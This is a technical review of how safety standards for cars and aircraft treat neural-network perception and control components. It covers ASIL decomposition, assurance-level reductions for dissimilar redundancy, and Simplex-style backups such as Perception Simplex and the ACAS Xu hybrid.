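A driverless car must also meet the opposite requirement of never braking hard without cause, because another car may be close behind. Abbaspour and colleagues list some kinds of unwanted deceleration as ASIL D risks. If the network is at QM(D) for both requirements, the assured part must brake whenever it finds a pedestrian and block hard braking whenever it finds none. The network's request for hard braking then has no effect on the car, however good the network is.

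Designers can let the network handle a middle range of actions on its own, such as braking gently or slowing the car beside a crowded pavement, while hard braking depends on the assured part. This probably makes the car safer, but it doesn't strengthen the ASIL D claim, which still depends on what the assured part can detect.

### The dispute over QM-rated perception

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm criticize a common reading of the QM label. They report that some engineers treat a QM component as irrelevant to safety and so leave it out of the ISO 21448 analysis, which covers hazards that arise without any fault. They argue that perception software labeled QM can still cause accidents without any fault.

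Their worked example is hands-off driving in a car whose driver must supervise at all times. The feature is meant only for certain roads, such as motorways, and the car uses learned perception to decide whether it is on one. The hazard arises when the car is on a similar road close to a motorway and the software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong trajectory, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

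Under ISO 26262, the team rated unintended activation S2, E2 and C2. The sum is 6, so the safety goal is QM, and the team added that the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe. The ISO 21448 analysis used the same severity and controllability ratings but left out exposure. By the team's account, ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability above zero. The two procedures can therefore give different results for the same hazard, most likely when it arises in rare situations.

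The example assumes, without establishing, that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, in order to show what would follow. The rating is also debatable. The paper notes that drivers may not know which conditions hands-off driving requires, which suggests C3 rather than C2. With C3, the sum would be 7 and the goal would be ASIL A. On that view, the error is in the team's controllability rating, which was one class too low, rather than in the QM label.

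Defenders of decomposition also reply that a network rated QM(D) after a split always has a D(D) partner that meets the whole requirement without it. In the hands-off example, by contrast, QM comes from the hazard rating itself, so ISO 26262 requires no other part to prevent the hazard. This reply is a complete answer for the steering limit, since the limiter cuts off an excessive command whatever caused it.

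For braking, the reply is weaker. ASIL D methods reduce the chance of a design error in the lidar program, but even a program without errors may receive too few laser returns from a distant person in dark clothes. Engineers therefore also have to apply ISO 21448 to the pair and show that the D(D) part perceives well enough, which the D(D) label does not establish. That part also protects only against violations of the requirement that the engineers split, so if the network can cause a hazard that nobody listed, no D(D) part guards against it.

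Defenders of decomposition can therefore accept Abbaspour and colleagues' recommendation to analyse every learned perception component under ISO 21448, whatever its label, without giving it up. The recommended remedy for the hands-off hazard is for the car to confirm its location with diverse sensing, such as satellite positioning, cameras and radar, which is itself a form of dissimilar redundancy.

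### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the car industry's specification for the safety of AI components. It complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 without replacing them, so the hazard rating and any decomposition still determine a learned component's ASIL or QM label. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the specification describes a life cycle in which engineers derive safety requirements for the AI component and link each one to requirements on the training data. The engineers then analyse the component for faults and errors, test it alone and inside the larger system, and monitor it in use. A modified component needs new approval before it returns to operation.

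The specification gives no method for converting an ASIL into an error rate. To illustrate the derivation, Abbaspour and colleagues choose their own numbers for the software that decides whether the car is on a permitted road. The software should be right at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It should compute a confidence score at least five times a second and, if the score falls below 0.80, request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

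These numbers differ greatly in strictness. At five classifications a second, a system makes 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99 per cent would permit 1,800 of these to be wrong, while the other requirement permits only one. Even one is a lot compared with the paper's example acceptance target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so the driver and the rest of the car must prevent at least 999 in every 1,000 false classifications from leading to an undesired event. Two manufacturers with the same ASIL could choose quite different numbers, and each would have to defend its choice in the safety case.

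### Lower levels for dissimilar members in aircraft

Aviation grades a function by the worst effect of its failure. A catastrophic effect requires DAL A, a hazardous one B, a major one C and a minor one D, while E is for functions with no effect on safety. Engineers who follow ARP 4754 then work out which combinations of errors could produce the effect. If an error in one part is enough, that part needs the full level. If the effect requires errors in several independent parts, called members, some of them may have lower levels:

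| Worst effect | Level of the function | Option 1: one member at the full level | Option 2: two members one level lower | Minimum for any further member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A | B + B | C |
| Hazardous | B | B | C + C | D |
| Major | C | C | D + D | E |

These are minimums. A further member also needs whatever level its own worst individual error would require.

Members can be independent in two ways. Functional independence means they do different things, so a mistake in one set of requirements does not affect the other. Item independence means engineers develop them separately, so a coding or design error is unlikely to appear in both. Two programs that perform the same task from the same requirements have at most item independence. The programs may then have lower assurance levels, but their shared requirements keep the level assigned to the whole function.

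The minimum in the last column is the main difference from the car industry, where an ASIL D requirement can be split between two elements so that one is rated only QM. In an aircraft, if the combined failure of two members would be catastrophic, each needs at least DAL C, even if the other has DAL A.

This matters for neural networks because DO-178C, aviation's software standard, has 26 objectives at DAL D and 62 at DAL C. At D, engineers mostly have to state what the software should do and test whether it does so. At C, they also have to write detailed low-level requirements, trace them to the high-level ones and measure how much of the code their tests execute. For a trained network, these additional steps cannot produce meaningful evidence. A network that can reach DAL D but not DAL C can share a DAL C function with a second, dissimilar network, or a DAL B function with a conventional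 member at DAL B. The table does not allow it as a member in a DAL A function.

### The Runway Sign Classifier

*Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, applies the D + D option to a perception system. A forward-facing camera on a taxiing aircraft films the signs beside runways and taxiways, and neural networks locate each sign and read its type. In their analysis, the required assurance level depends on how the aircraft uses the result. If the system only informs pilots who are already watching for signs, DAL D is enough. If it triggers a cockpit warning or automatic braking, for instance when the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without clearance, it needs DAL C. Fully autonomous taxiing would need DAL B or A.

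The team had already argued that a single network met DAL D. For DAL C, it added a second network and a monitor that compares the two:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Image-processing core | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python with PyTorch |
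| Source of training images | FlightGear, a flight simulator | X-Plane, another flight simulator |

Different people developed the networks, and the team kept the two sets of images in separate repositories. It also required different hardware and different people to verify each network.

The two networks still share one camera, and the same data requirements apply to both sets of images. The requirements list airports in San Francisco, Boston and San Diego, four kinds of weather, and distances from 10 to 16 metres. They include morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk, but not night. If the requirements omit a condition that matters, both networks may lack training for it, even though their layers and programming languages differ.

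The monitor passes on the first network's result if both networks report the same type of sign and their bounding boxes have an intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) of at least 0.32. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid.

This threshold is lenient. Two boxes of equal size still score about 0.33 when one is offset sideways by half its width. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, based on the scores they had measured on the FlightGear test images. They did not base the choice on how many wrong results it would block. They report a mean score of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.54, which can't be right, since a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean has a standard deviation of at most 0.47.

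The second network's average precision on its test images was 100 per cent at the chosen thresholds. But these images also came from a simulator, and the team did not measure how often both networks make the same mistake. The case for D + D depends on such mistakes being rare, and the monitor can't detect them because it only checks for disagreement. If both networks overlook a holding-position sign, they agree, and the aircraft gets no warning. The system also gives no warning when it rejects its own output as invalid. The design mainly protects against a wrong reading by one network, and pilots still have to notice when a reading is missing.

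For the certification argument, the team examined 23 objectives that apply at DAL C but not at DAL D. It left out planning, source code and other areas where it thought machine learning posed no special difficulty. The team treated the training images as high-level requirements and the trained networks as low-level requirements, so testing the networks counted as checking the low-level requirements against the high-level ones. On this basis, the team claims to have met 14 objectives directly and to have covered four more by testing the models rather than the final code on the aircraft's hardware.

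It attributes the remaining five to the architecture, although its own table gives that justification for only four:

- identifying derived requirements, which are those that do not trace to anything above them;
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones;
- covering the low-level requirements with tests;
- executing every statement of the code in tests.

According to the table, ordinary methods could do the fifth, an analysis of how software components pass data and control to one another, but the study did not include it.

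A second network does not supply this missing evidence of traceability and coverage. The argument for adding one is that each network's possible mistakes matter less if both networks would have to make the same mistake at the same moment for the comparison to miss it. This is a reasonable argument for comparing two networks, but its strength depends on how often they make the same mistake, which the study does not establish. The paper's title calls the system certifiable, which is the team's own assessment and not an aviation authority's decision.

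### What credit authorities give

The US Department of Defense's handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, relies on a companion standard, MIL-STD-882E, for system safety. That standard has a rule for software in general, which assigns a criticality index of 1, the highest, to software that could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. If redundant, independent mechanisms would prevent the catastrophe in time, the index is 2 instead.

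Index 1 requires engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 requires the same except for the code analysis. This relaxes the requirements only slightly for a neural network, because engineers must still analyse the design, and much of a network's design is in its weights.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers a harder case than runway signs. It describes a hypothetical aircraft that steers itself to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the centre line, and the flight management system and autopilot steer accordingly. The team, from GE's aerospace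 and energy businesses, assumed DAL A to make the test demanding, and considered versions with and without a human who can override the system.

Paul and colleagues argue that the component has the Overarching Properties of intent, correctness and innocuity, which Bloomfield and Rushby also use, rather than starting from the DO-178C objectives. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. Paul and colleagues connect the network's behaviour to aircraft-level hazards, so their argument includes the surrounding system from the start. However, the report is research, not FAA policy, so applicants cannot rely on it for a particular reduction in assurance level.

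Three cameras would not automatically justify a lower assurance level under ARP 4754 either. They help if dirt covers one lens. But if copies of the same trained network process all three images, the copies count as one member, and snow on the centre line would affect all of them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its position on AI. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI and invited comments until 12 August. The issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. In a September overview for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described the issue as a step towards future rulemaking.

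The overview states that assurance effort should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the AI, a general principle that favours architectural arguments. EASA applies this to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This concession is for tools and does not set an assurance level for a network that steers an aircraft.

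Proposed Issue 03 apparently also contains a different kind of reduction. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the proposal's opening chapters, an AI system shown to make operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one. An EASA board would decide each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions. It would depend on the function's safety benefit rather than on having a backup, so a single network without a monitor might in principle qualify.

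EASA's approach could also make some of the Runway Sign Classifier's argument unnecessary. Dmitriev and colleagues compared their objectives with the agency's 2023 guidance and found that it had no counterpart to the four they had assigned to the architecture. An applicant who follows guidance of that kind would not need a second network to compensate for missing code coverage, but would still need one if the first network made too many mistakes.

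SAE and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA listed the standard as still in progress. EASA also described Issue 02 as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, though it can refer to the paper in individual projects through a Certification Review Item, a document that sets out how to resolve an issue in a particular certification.

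## Dissimilar backups that use no machine learning

The second network in the Runway Sign Classifier gave assessors another set of weights that nobody can trace to requirements. A backup in conventional code avoids that problem, but it must also satisfy the competence premise and keep the system safe without the network. Engineers can be fairly confident that it will when a conventional program for the whole task already exists, but less so when they chose a network because nobody could write one.

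### What can differ between a network and its backup

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, contrast identical copies of a program with functional redundancy, in which systems of different design do the same job. Satellite positioning and inertial navigation, for example, both locate a vehicle, but only satellite positioning needs a radio signal from outside. A backup can differ from the network in several respects, and each leaves some shared weaknesses in place:

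| What differs | Example | What can still defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A network recognises a car by its appearance; a geometric program finds it in the same camera images | Mud on the lens |
| Sensor | The backup has a camera of its own | Low sun that dazzles both cameras |
| Physical principle | The network uses a camera, the backup a radar | Requirements that omit a type of obstacle |
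| Specification | The network must brake for pedestrians, the backup for any solid object in the car's path | A sensor that both use |
| Team | Different engineers develop the two parts | A gap in the requirements that both teams follow |

Using different teams probably adds the least dissimilarity by itself. For example, the two networks of the Runway Sign Classifier had different developers but the same data requirements. A different specification may add the most. A backup that brakes for any solid object does not have to recognise pedestrians, but it would also brake for an empty cardboard box that the car could safely drive over.

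Backups also differ in how much they do. Some perform the same function as the network, so the system can continue normally after a handover. Others perform a smaller function, such as braking to a standstill, which ends the journey to keep the system safe.

### Networks that approximate the ACAS Xu tables

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones and air taxis, provides an example of a backup with the same function as the learned component. Once a second, the system represents the aircraft's encounter with another aircraft (the intruder) as six numbers: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they lose vertical separation. It looks these up in precomputed tables, which contain a cost for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The aircraft follows the advisory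 with the lowest cost.

The tables take up about 4 GB, and few memory chips of that size meet the constraints of avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the costs. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) puts these networks at 150 MB, but Pagetti (2023), a member of the same team, gave 3 MB in a talk. The smaller figure is more plausible, because a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons has about 13,300 parameters, so 45 of them need about 2.4 MB at four bytes per parameter.

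The networks sometimes choose a different advisory from the tables, which could cause a collision. Damour and colleagues built a hybrid that finds these cases before the aircraft flies:

1. Cut the space of possible encounters into boxes, using the grid values of the table as boundaries.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Use verification tools to determine which advisories the network could output anywhere in the box.
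4. If all of them are on the list from the corners, let the network handle the box.
5. If not, or if the tools cannot prove it, keep the table's entries for that box on board.

In flight, a check module determines which box the aircraft is in and uses either the network or the retained entries, whichever the engineers chose for that box in advance. The choice therefore does not depend on how well the network seems to be working.

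For the proofs, the team first ran DeepPoly, a fast tool that overestimates the range of outputs a network can produce. If the overestimate contains only permitted advisories, the proof is complete. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, so the team then used two slower tools, Reluplex and Planet. For 304,000 boxes, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the slower tools took between 48 and 63 hours, depending on the network.

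| Networks | Memory for retained boxes | Approximate number of boxes | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier networks | 974 kB | 40,600 | 13% |
| New networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons | 4.1 kB | 170 | 0.06% |
| New networks with hidden layers narrowing from 128 to 16 neurons | 4.0 kB | 170 | 0.06% |

The last two columns are calculated from the 24 bytes that the team allows per box. That is just enough for the six coordinates of two opposite corners, so the table entries would need some extra space. Even so, the retained part is tiny compared with the original 4 GB.

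The new networks did so much better partly because the team trained them on the whole table and tested them on the same data. This test suits ACAS Xu because the table covers the entire range of encounters and the team wanted the networks to memorise it as closely as possible. The same test would be almost worthless for a pedestrian detector, since the network could have memorised the images.

Damour and colleagues considered only horizontal manoeuvres and fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second (about 133 and 126 metres per second). Allowing the speeds to vary would increase the number of boxes 121-fold, to 36.8 million. If the same share of proofs failed, the new networks would still need less than 1 MB of retained boxes, but verification would take about eight months on the same computers instead of 48 hours. The team argues that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of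 the time. That is a good reason to start with them, but other speeds would still need their own proofs.

Damour and colleagues also write that the hybrid's outputs will be exactly those of the tables, but the property they check does not guarantee this near the boundaries between advisories. In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so a network that passes must output that advisory. In the rest, the corners differ, and a network passes if it outputs any of their advisories. An aircraft flying along such a boundary could therefore receive a different sequence of turns from the one the tables would give. The team also compares the two systems in simulated encounters, which is a sensible way to look for such differences.

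### Why the hybrid works for ACAS Xu

The hybrid is possible because a complete reference without machine learning existed before anyone trained a network. The ACAS Xu standard includes the tables, so they define the right advisory for every encounter. Engineers can therefore check the networks against a full specification, which a pedestrian detector lacks. The backup consists of entries from the same tables, so it is correct by the standard used to check the networks. The hybrid does not correct errors in the tables or in the intruder's measured position.

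The small number of inputs also makes checking easier, because engineers can divide a space with three or five dimensions into boxes and examine each one. A modest camera image has a million pixels, and dividing the brightness of each into just two ranges would give 2 to the power of a million boxes.

In this design, the network saves memory but does not improve collision avoidance. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* notes that the original policy considers only one intruder at a time and proposes learning a better one that also handles encounters between several aircraft. The tables could no longer serve as the reference for such a network, because every improvement would count as a deviation. A designer could still keep them as a backup for encounters with one intruder, but there would be no proven backup for the crowded encounters that motivated the new policy.

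### Finding obstacles without recognising them

There is no table of correct driving decisions, so Bansal and colleagues gave their backup a smaller function. They looked at four fatal collisions for which investigation reports are public. In three, the car's automation did not detect a lorry or a crash barrier in its path, and in the fourth it disregarded a pedestrian after reclassifying her. Their design, Perception Simplex, therefore guards only against the learned software failing to report an obstacle that exists.

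The learned software is Apollo 5.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. A safety layer runs beside it and uses a conventional lidar program called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each pointing at a slightly different angle. In each direction, the program starts with the lowest beam, which hits the road near the car, and works upwards, calculating the slope between consecutive points. On a flat road the slope stays near zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the program classifies the point as an obstacle.

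The safety layer brakes for obstacles without classifying them. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a car can avoid a set of obstacles if it knows only which parts of the road they occupy. For each obstacle, the safety layer needs the distance, with a bounded error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It brakes if the learned software has not reported the obstacle and the car and obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop.

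Because the program is trigonometry, the team could derive how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. The answer is a line of the form *y* ≥ *ax* + *b*, where *y* is the height, *x* the distance, and *a* and *b* depend on the lidar and its mounting. This gives a guaranteed detection range for any minimum height. If *D* is the part of that range available for stopping, *L* the delay before braking and *a* (now the deceleration) the braking rate, the car can stop in time at any speed up to

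*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, like the back of a saloon car, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the limit was 17.71 metres per second (64 kilometres per hour), which corresponds to a guaranteed range of about 21 metres. The 10-millisecond delay is optimistic, since the slowest runs of the two safety programs took 48 milliseconds in total, but using that value only lowers the limit to 17.4 metres per second.

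A better lidar has a much larger effect. With the 64-beam lidar on the cars that recorded the team's test data, the calculated bounds stay below half a metre out to 75 metres. The same formula then allows motorway speeds of about 33 metres per second.

### How good the evidence for the lidar check is

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in 2,400 simulated runs, in which the car approached another vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second from 10 to 100 metres away. In a third of the runs, they removed the vehicle from the learned software's output. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of an ideal reference that braked from the first moment. Above it, the car collided more often than the reference.

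In simulation, the design behaved as the derivation predicts, at least for one type of obstacle. The team also ran the lidar program on real recordings from 16 clear-weather scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset. These scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected, and the team inspected the other 163 by hand. The team attributed 153 of these to labels that were misplaced or larger than the object, and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had split in two. It concluded that the program had missed none of the obstacles.

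This is encouraging, but the count overstates the evidence because the same vehicle appears in many consecutive frames, so the 7,565 obstacles are not independent trials. Even if they were, zero misses would only support a miss rate below about one in 2,500 with 95 per cent confidence. The people who explained away the 163 cases had also designed the system. The derivation is better evidence than the recordings, as long as its assumptions hold.

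Weather can violate those assumptions, because the lidar must receive a return from the first solid surface that each beam hits. The team estimates that haze cuts a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog cuts it a hundredfold. In haze, the simulated lidar's range would fall from 100 metres to 10, and the safe speed would fall to about 12 metres per second. In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre, too short for even the lowest beam, which reaches the road 3.9 metres ahead. The program needs a point on the road before the obstacle, so the guarantee would not hold at any speed.

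The guarantee also covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. It does not cover a person who walks into the road from the side, although the safety layer may still brake in time. The derivation leaves out the parts of the program that suppress false alarms, so it does not show how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

Bansal and colleagues illustrate another limitation with a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the learned software misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the software detects it, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting it might be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot compare the two. This avoids some harmful interventions, but the backup then protects against missed obstacles and not against bad decisions about detected ones.

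### Adding the network's lane markings

The lidar program has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked safely beside the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving the safety layer the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything farther away.

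The team tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with a network called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, it recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system had ten runs per scenario:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in a neighbouring lane: runs completed | Time for a completed run |
|---|---|---|---|
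| Network alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| With lane markings | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

The lane markings clearly helped the car keep going, though the test used one simple scene without traffic. Using them also made the safety layer depend on a learned component, which safety standards normally rule out. Bansal and colleagues defend this with a theorem that the car remains protected whenever only the obstacle detector fails, provided that the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not feed into each other. The theorem does not cover a safety layer that uses an earlier stage of the obstacle detector, such as a learned filter for the lidar points, because one error there could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer.

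The problem arises when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose the network misses a stationary lorry ahead and also places the lane boundary too far to one side, so that the lorry appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but the new design would only release the accelerator.

Let *f*₁ be the chance that the lane error causes an accident by itself, *f*₂ the chance that an unprotected missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues give the probability of an accident as *f*₁ with Perception Simplex and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) with the lane markings. They call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on these three probabilities. With *f*₁ = 0.1, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.5, the probability of an accident rises from 0.10 to about 0.51, compared with 0.91 for the network alone.

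They reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway and that neither design is claimed to protect it. This is true of the formal guarantee, but a passenger would still prefer the car that brakes. Double failures may also be fairly common, because TransFuser++ computes lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data within a single network. The theorem's condition rules out one output feeding into the other, but not a common cause of both failures.

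In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer can also send information to the learned planner. When it finds a missed obstacle, it can pass on the location and ask for a new path. The car follows this path only if the safety layer has verified it, and brakes otherwise. This link seems the more promising of the two, because the learned planner supplies the driving skill and the assured safety layer only has to check the path. TransFuser++ cannot accept such information, so the team tested the link in a different simulator, nuPlan, where the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. No experiment has yet combined the two links in one car, and the proofs assume stationary obstacles and working sensors.

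### The two driving stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA supplies the driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car. It calls the design "dual-stack", where a stack is the chain of programs from sensing to driving commands. According to the company, an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving, while a parallel classical safety stack adds redundancy and guardrails. Kani, NVIDIA's vice president for automotive, claims in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy extends across sensing, planning and execution.

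Accounts differ on how the car chooses between the stacks. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to a simpler, safer system when confidence is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a less reliable source, describes a demonstration by another NVIDIA vice president, Sarah Tariq. It says the car picks the safest and most comfortable path from the two stacks, usually the AI's.

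These could be partial descriptions of one mechanism, but if they are separate designs, they have different weaknesses. If the handover depends on the network's own confidence, a network that misreads the road with high confidence stays in control. If the car instead scores both paths, safety depends on how accurately the scoring program represents the road and how much weight it gives to comfort. The classical stack does not necessarily limit what the AI can do in either case.

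An outsider cannot settle this from these public accounts. In them, the company gives no rule or threshold for the choice and does not state whether the evaluator is itself a learned component. It also does not define "classical". A stack with hand-written planning rules may still use neural networks to find pedestrians, in which case it would not be a backup without machine learning. The company gives no figures for how often the classical stack takes over, or in how many dangerous situations it would prevent an accident.

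Kani also lists outside assessments. NVIDIA's operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to ASIL D, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland performed a safety assessment of the driving software under United Nations rules. ASIL D conformance is good evidence for the partitions between programs but does not show that the classical stack can drive or stop the car safely. The partitions matter in the CLA because, according to RoboHorizon, both stacks run on one chip.

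The CLA's software is a level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it and take over when it errs. The driver is therefore a further backup that uses no machine learning. NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz also plan a version of the S-Class for robotaxi services. Adhimi, in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class*, reports that this version has the same pair of stacks, with redundant computers and a mix of cameras, radar and lidar. Because it would have no driver to take over, the competence of its second stack would matter much more than it does in the CLA.

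### Mobileye's second complete driver

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, designs its backup to handle the whole driving task. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one of which drives on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar alone. In a production car, the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel each build a complete model of the surroundings, using different physical principles. Mobileye also varies the algorithms within a channel, for example by finding vehicles both through pattern recognition in one camera's images and through triangulation between several cameras.

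Mobileye combines such systems as a primary, a guardian and a fallback. The primary proposes a path, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. The car follows the primary's path if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's path otherwise. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake, this gives the same result as a majority vote. It also works when three systems would give three different answers, such as on the shape of a lane.

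Mobileye states a theorem for this arrangement: if each system fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of order ε². A wrong result requires two failures: the primary is wrong and the guardian approves it, the primary and the fallback are both wrong, or the guardian rejects a good path and the fallback is wrong. Each case has a probability of at most ε², so the total is at most 3ε². If every system fails in one situation in 1,000, the combination fails in at most three in a million.

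The company claims this also makes validation much easier, because each channel needs only tens of thousands of hours of data, while a system that merges all sensors at the start needs hundreds of millions. Both the theorem and this claim depend on the channels failing independently. Using different sensors makes that more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, since heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar at the same time.

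Mobileye's fallback is a full self-driving system, so it can continue the journey, but it probably uses machine learning. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes sensing, planning and acting as separate components, each with its own dedicated models. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, also describes Waymo's robotaxi software as a compound AI system, centred on lidar rather than cameras. That is a competitor's summary, and it does not explain what takes over when Waymo's main software fails.

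### Able to drive, or simple enough to assure

A backup simple enough to assure may be too limited to drive, and one that can drive in traffic may itself need machine learning. Perception Simplex can brake for a parked lorry but cannot by itself find a way around it. Mobileye's fallback can presumably do both, but if it contains neural networks, engineers need evidence about those networks too.

Defenders of simple backups can reply that the backup only has to bring the system to a safe state, which may be much easier than driving. This reply is convincing for the Sant'Anna rover, which can stop anywhere in its corridor without endangering anyone. It is also fairly convincing for a slow shuttle on a private road, where nobody approaches fast from behind and the operator can keep the speed below the limit the lidar check supports.

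On a motorway, a car that stops in the left lane is not in a safe state, so the backup may have to move it to the hard shoulder. If each lane change takes four seconds and a vehicle in the next lane is approaching from behind, 10 metres per second faster than the car, that vehicle gains 40 metres during the lane change. The backup must therefore detect moving vehicles well over 40 metres behind, estimate their speeds and find a gap, all while the car is slowing down. Perception Simplex's guarantee covers none of this. Conventional code that uses radar might manage it, but it would be a much larger program to assure than one that only brakes.

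UNICAR*agil*'s Safe Halt avoids some of this work by following a path that the normal driving software has already computed. This helps if the software crashes, since the last path was probably sound, but it helps less if the software has interpreted the road incorrectly. Even a good path can quickly become unsafe, because other vehicles can move into it while the car is still braking.

The reply also fails when the danger is moving towards the car. To stop for a person stepping off the pavement, for example, the backup has to predict what people will do. Stopping can also leave the car in danger, for example on a level crossing. In such situations, the backup needs much of the perception and judgement that engineers wanted a network for in order to reach a safe state.

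An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its backup has to keep flying it. For decades, engineers have written conventional programs that fly aircraft, and on NASA's F-15 the conventional control laws took over whenever the limiter disengaged the network. A backup is harder to build for the hypothetical aircraft that uses cameras to steer along the runway after touchdown. If the runway has a localizer, the radio transmitter that guides aircraft to the centre line during instrument landings, a conventional backup could follow its signal. Without a localizer, the backup would need another way to find the centre line, and if only camera images were available, it would have to solve the same perception problem as the network.

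## Simplex designs and the states a backup can recover from

A Simplex design pairs an unverified controller, here a neural network, with an assured backup. It needs a rule for switching to the backup while the backup can still save the system, and engineers derive this rule from what the backup can do. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues introduced the design, and later researchers have changed nearly every part of it.

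### Why being safe now is not enough

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call the set of states that currently violate no safety requirement the constraint set. In their example, a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set, although no command can prevent the crash. Looking one step ahead helps very little. If a car at 20 metres per second checks every 0.1 seconds whether it will hit the wall before the next check, it reacts when the wall is two metres away, too late to stop. The first monitor on NASA's F-15 had a similar flaw, because it waited for the aircraft's motion to become excessive.

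Hobbs and colleagues define a safe set as a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves under a given controller once inside. The recoverable set is then the largest safe set under the backup controller.

The recoverable set is usually smaller than the viability kernel, which contains every state from which some sequence of commands could keep the system safe. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 metres from a parked lorry, and the next lane is empty. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 33 metres, so a backup that only brakes would hit the lorry. Moving 3 metres sideways at 4 metres per second squared takes 1.2 seconds, in which the car travels about 25 metres, so a swerve could avoid it. The state is viable but not recoverable, so the switching logic must prevent the network from bringing the car there.

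### The switching rule for a braking car

A Simplex design leaves the network in control only if the backup can recover from every state the system could reach before the next check. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

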